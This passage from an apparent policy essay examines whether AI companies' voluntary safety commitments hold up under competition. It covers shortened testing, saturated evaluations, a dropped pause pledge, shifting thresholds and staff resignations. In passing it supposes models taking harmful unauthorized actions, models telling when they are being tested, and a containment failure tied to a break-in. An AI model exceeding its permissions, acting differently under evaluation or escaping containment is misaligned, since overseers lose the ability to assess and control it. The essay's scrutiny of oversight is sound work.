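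METR's access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private report gave a best estimate just below 2, with the caveat that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement was accurate as a best estimate, but readers could not tell how close the company thought it was to its own threshold.

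### Too little evidence before release

Companies can also release a model too soon. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, a Financial Times article from April 2025, reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One person who had tested the older GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

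Automation helps with failures that testers know how to provoke, but rare failures require many tests. Suppose a model takes a harmful, unauthorized action in one task out of 10,000. Testers who run 1,000 tasks have a 90% chance of missing it. They need to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At 1,000 tasks a day, that takes a month. A company with a million users might see the same failure on the first day of release.

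More testing helps little if the tests are poor or if a model can tell it is being tested. On the forum LessWrong, wunan quoted a complaint that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, meaning that models scored near the maximum. Such results are little evidence against a coming acceleration.

Anthropic also relied on a staff survey for its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk, partly because the survey had too few participants and its questions were not detailed enough. A company that needs a reassuring result may turn to weaker evidence if tests cannot rule out a danger.

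Companies may also change a commitment when it is about to become inconvenient. Anthropic's earlier policy required it to stop training if a model reached a given threshold and the company could not be certain that it would be safe. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

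Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy, including if rivals did not make similar promises. The redesigned policy relies more on published plans, regular risk reports and outside review. The latest version appears to be *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

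A threshold written in 2023 may well poorly describe what is dangerous in 2026, so revising it is not in itself a sign of bad faith. But a company that revises a threshold after seeing a model's results can choose one that the model passes. Publishing the results under both the old and new thresholds could ease suspicion that the company did this.

Some employees thought their companies were not careful enough. Jacob Coxon, whose warnings reached Congress in September 2026, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

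*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. Resignations are a reason to investigate, since employees see evidence that outsiders do not. But people who resign in protest are unlikely to be typical of the staff, and their resignations do not show which test was too short or which release was too early.

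### Can voluntary commitments work?

A company can break a voluntary promise, or keep it in a way that nobody can check. Tech Trenches argues that outsiders never saw the original date for Anthropic's training run and won't see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule also exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

Companies face some penalties for breaking a promise. A false statement to investors can bring legal trouble, and California can fine developers that violate its disclosure law. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thinks that good practices help a company recruit, which pushes rivals to copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice had attracted them. Competition for recruits could make promises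 more credible, but only promises about practices that job candidates can see.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could check more. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to give them access similar to an employee's. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, praises this commitment but reports that the access given so far falls short of what was promised, because companies also want to protect their trade secrets. Amodei accepts that self-regulation is not a complete solution and wants a law.

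Vague thresholds are another weakness. OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on how many systems count as "many" and which ones count as well protected. METR's staff disagreed about Anthropic's threshold even though they had seen the same private data. But even an imprecise threshold gives outsiders something to test. For example, METR could criticize Anthropic's August report because the policy contained the number 2.

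A more precise threshold can measure the wrong thing. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry based largely on how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that different companies' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements that come from letting a model reason in steps. A company could therefore make its models much more capable while staying below such a limit.

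Competition is the most serious difficulty. As an invented example, suppose six more weeks of safety work would benefit a company by 2 units. Waiting also sets it back by 1 unit if its rivals wait too, and by 3 if they do not. Each company would then gain 1 unit from a joint delay but lose 1 from waiting alone, so all of them might release early even though each would prefer that they all wait. Shared standards could solve this if the companies could verify that their rivals were following them.

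AI companies sometimes delay their work despite competition. OpenAI paused training without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards, and Anthropic postponed its next model while rivals continued. But voluntary delays may be shorter than companies think necessary. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Fear of falling behind competitors would explain the difference, though Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment that the company may extend.

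### Competition or psychological distance?

Nobody appears to have tested whether AI company staff demand more evidence about risks that feel distant. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both applied safeguards against biological weapons without proof that they were needed. When Anthropic met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, it began by evaluating the implications. The worst effects of such progress are more speculative than those of biological weapons, and the company could have responded differently because they seemed less likely. But slowing a company's research also affects its business much more than blocking some questions about weapons does.

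Competition fits the timing of other decisions better than the distance of the risk does. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause in February 2026, and its executives cited competitors. Its models were becoming more capable at the time, and the danger was, if anything, getting closer. If distance had been the main obstacle to pausing, the company should have become more willing to pause.

OpenAI's pause in August is harder to interpret. The break-in at Hugging Face may have made a hypothetical danger feel close, but it also showed that OpenAI's containment had failed, which would have been a good reason to pause no matter how close the danger felt.

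A law that made every company wait equally long would help separate the two explanations, because no company would fall behind its competitors by waiting. If companies then supported long delays for well-documented dangers such as cyberattacks but resisted them for more speculative ones, competition could not be the whole explanation. However, they might have judged the speculative dangers less likely.
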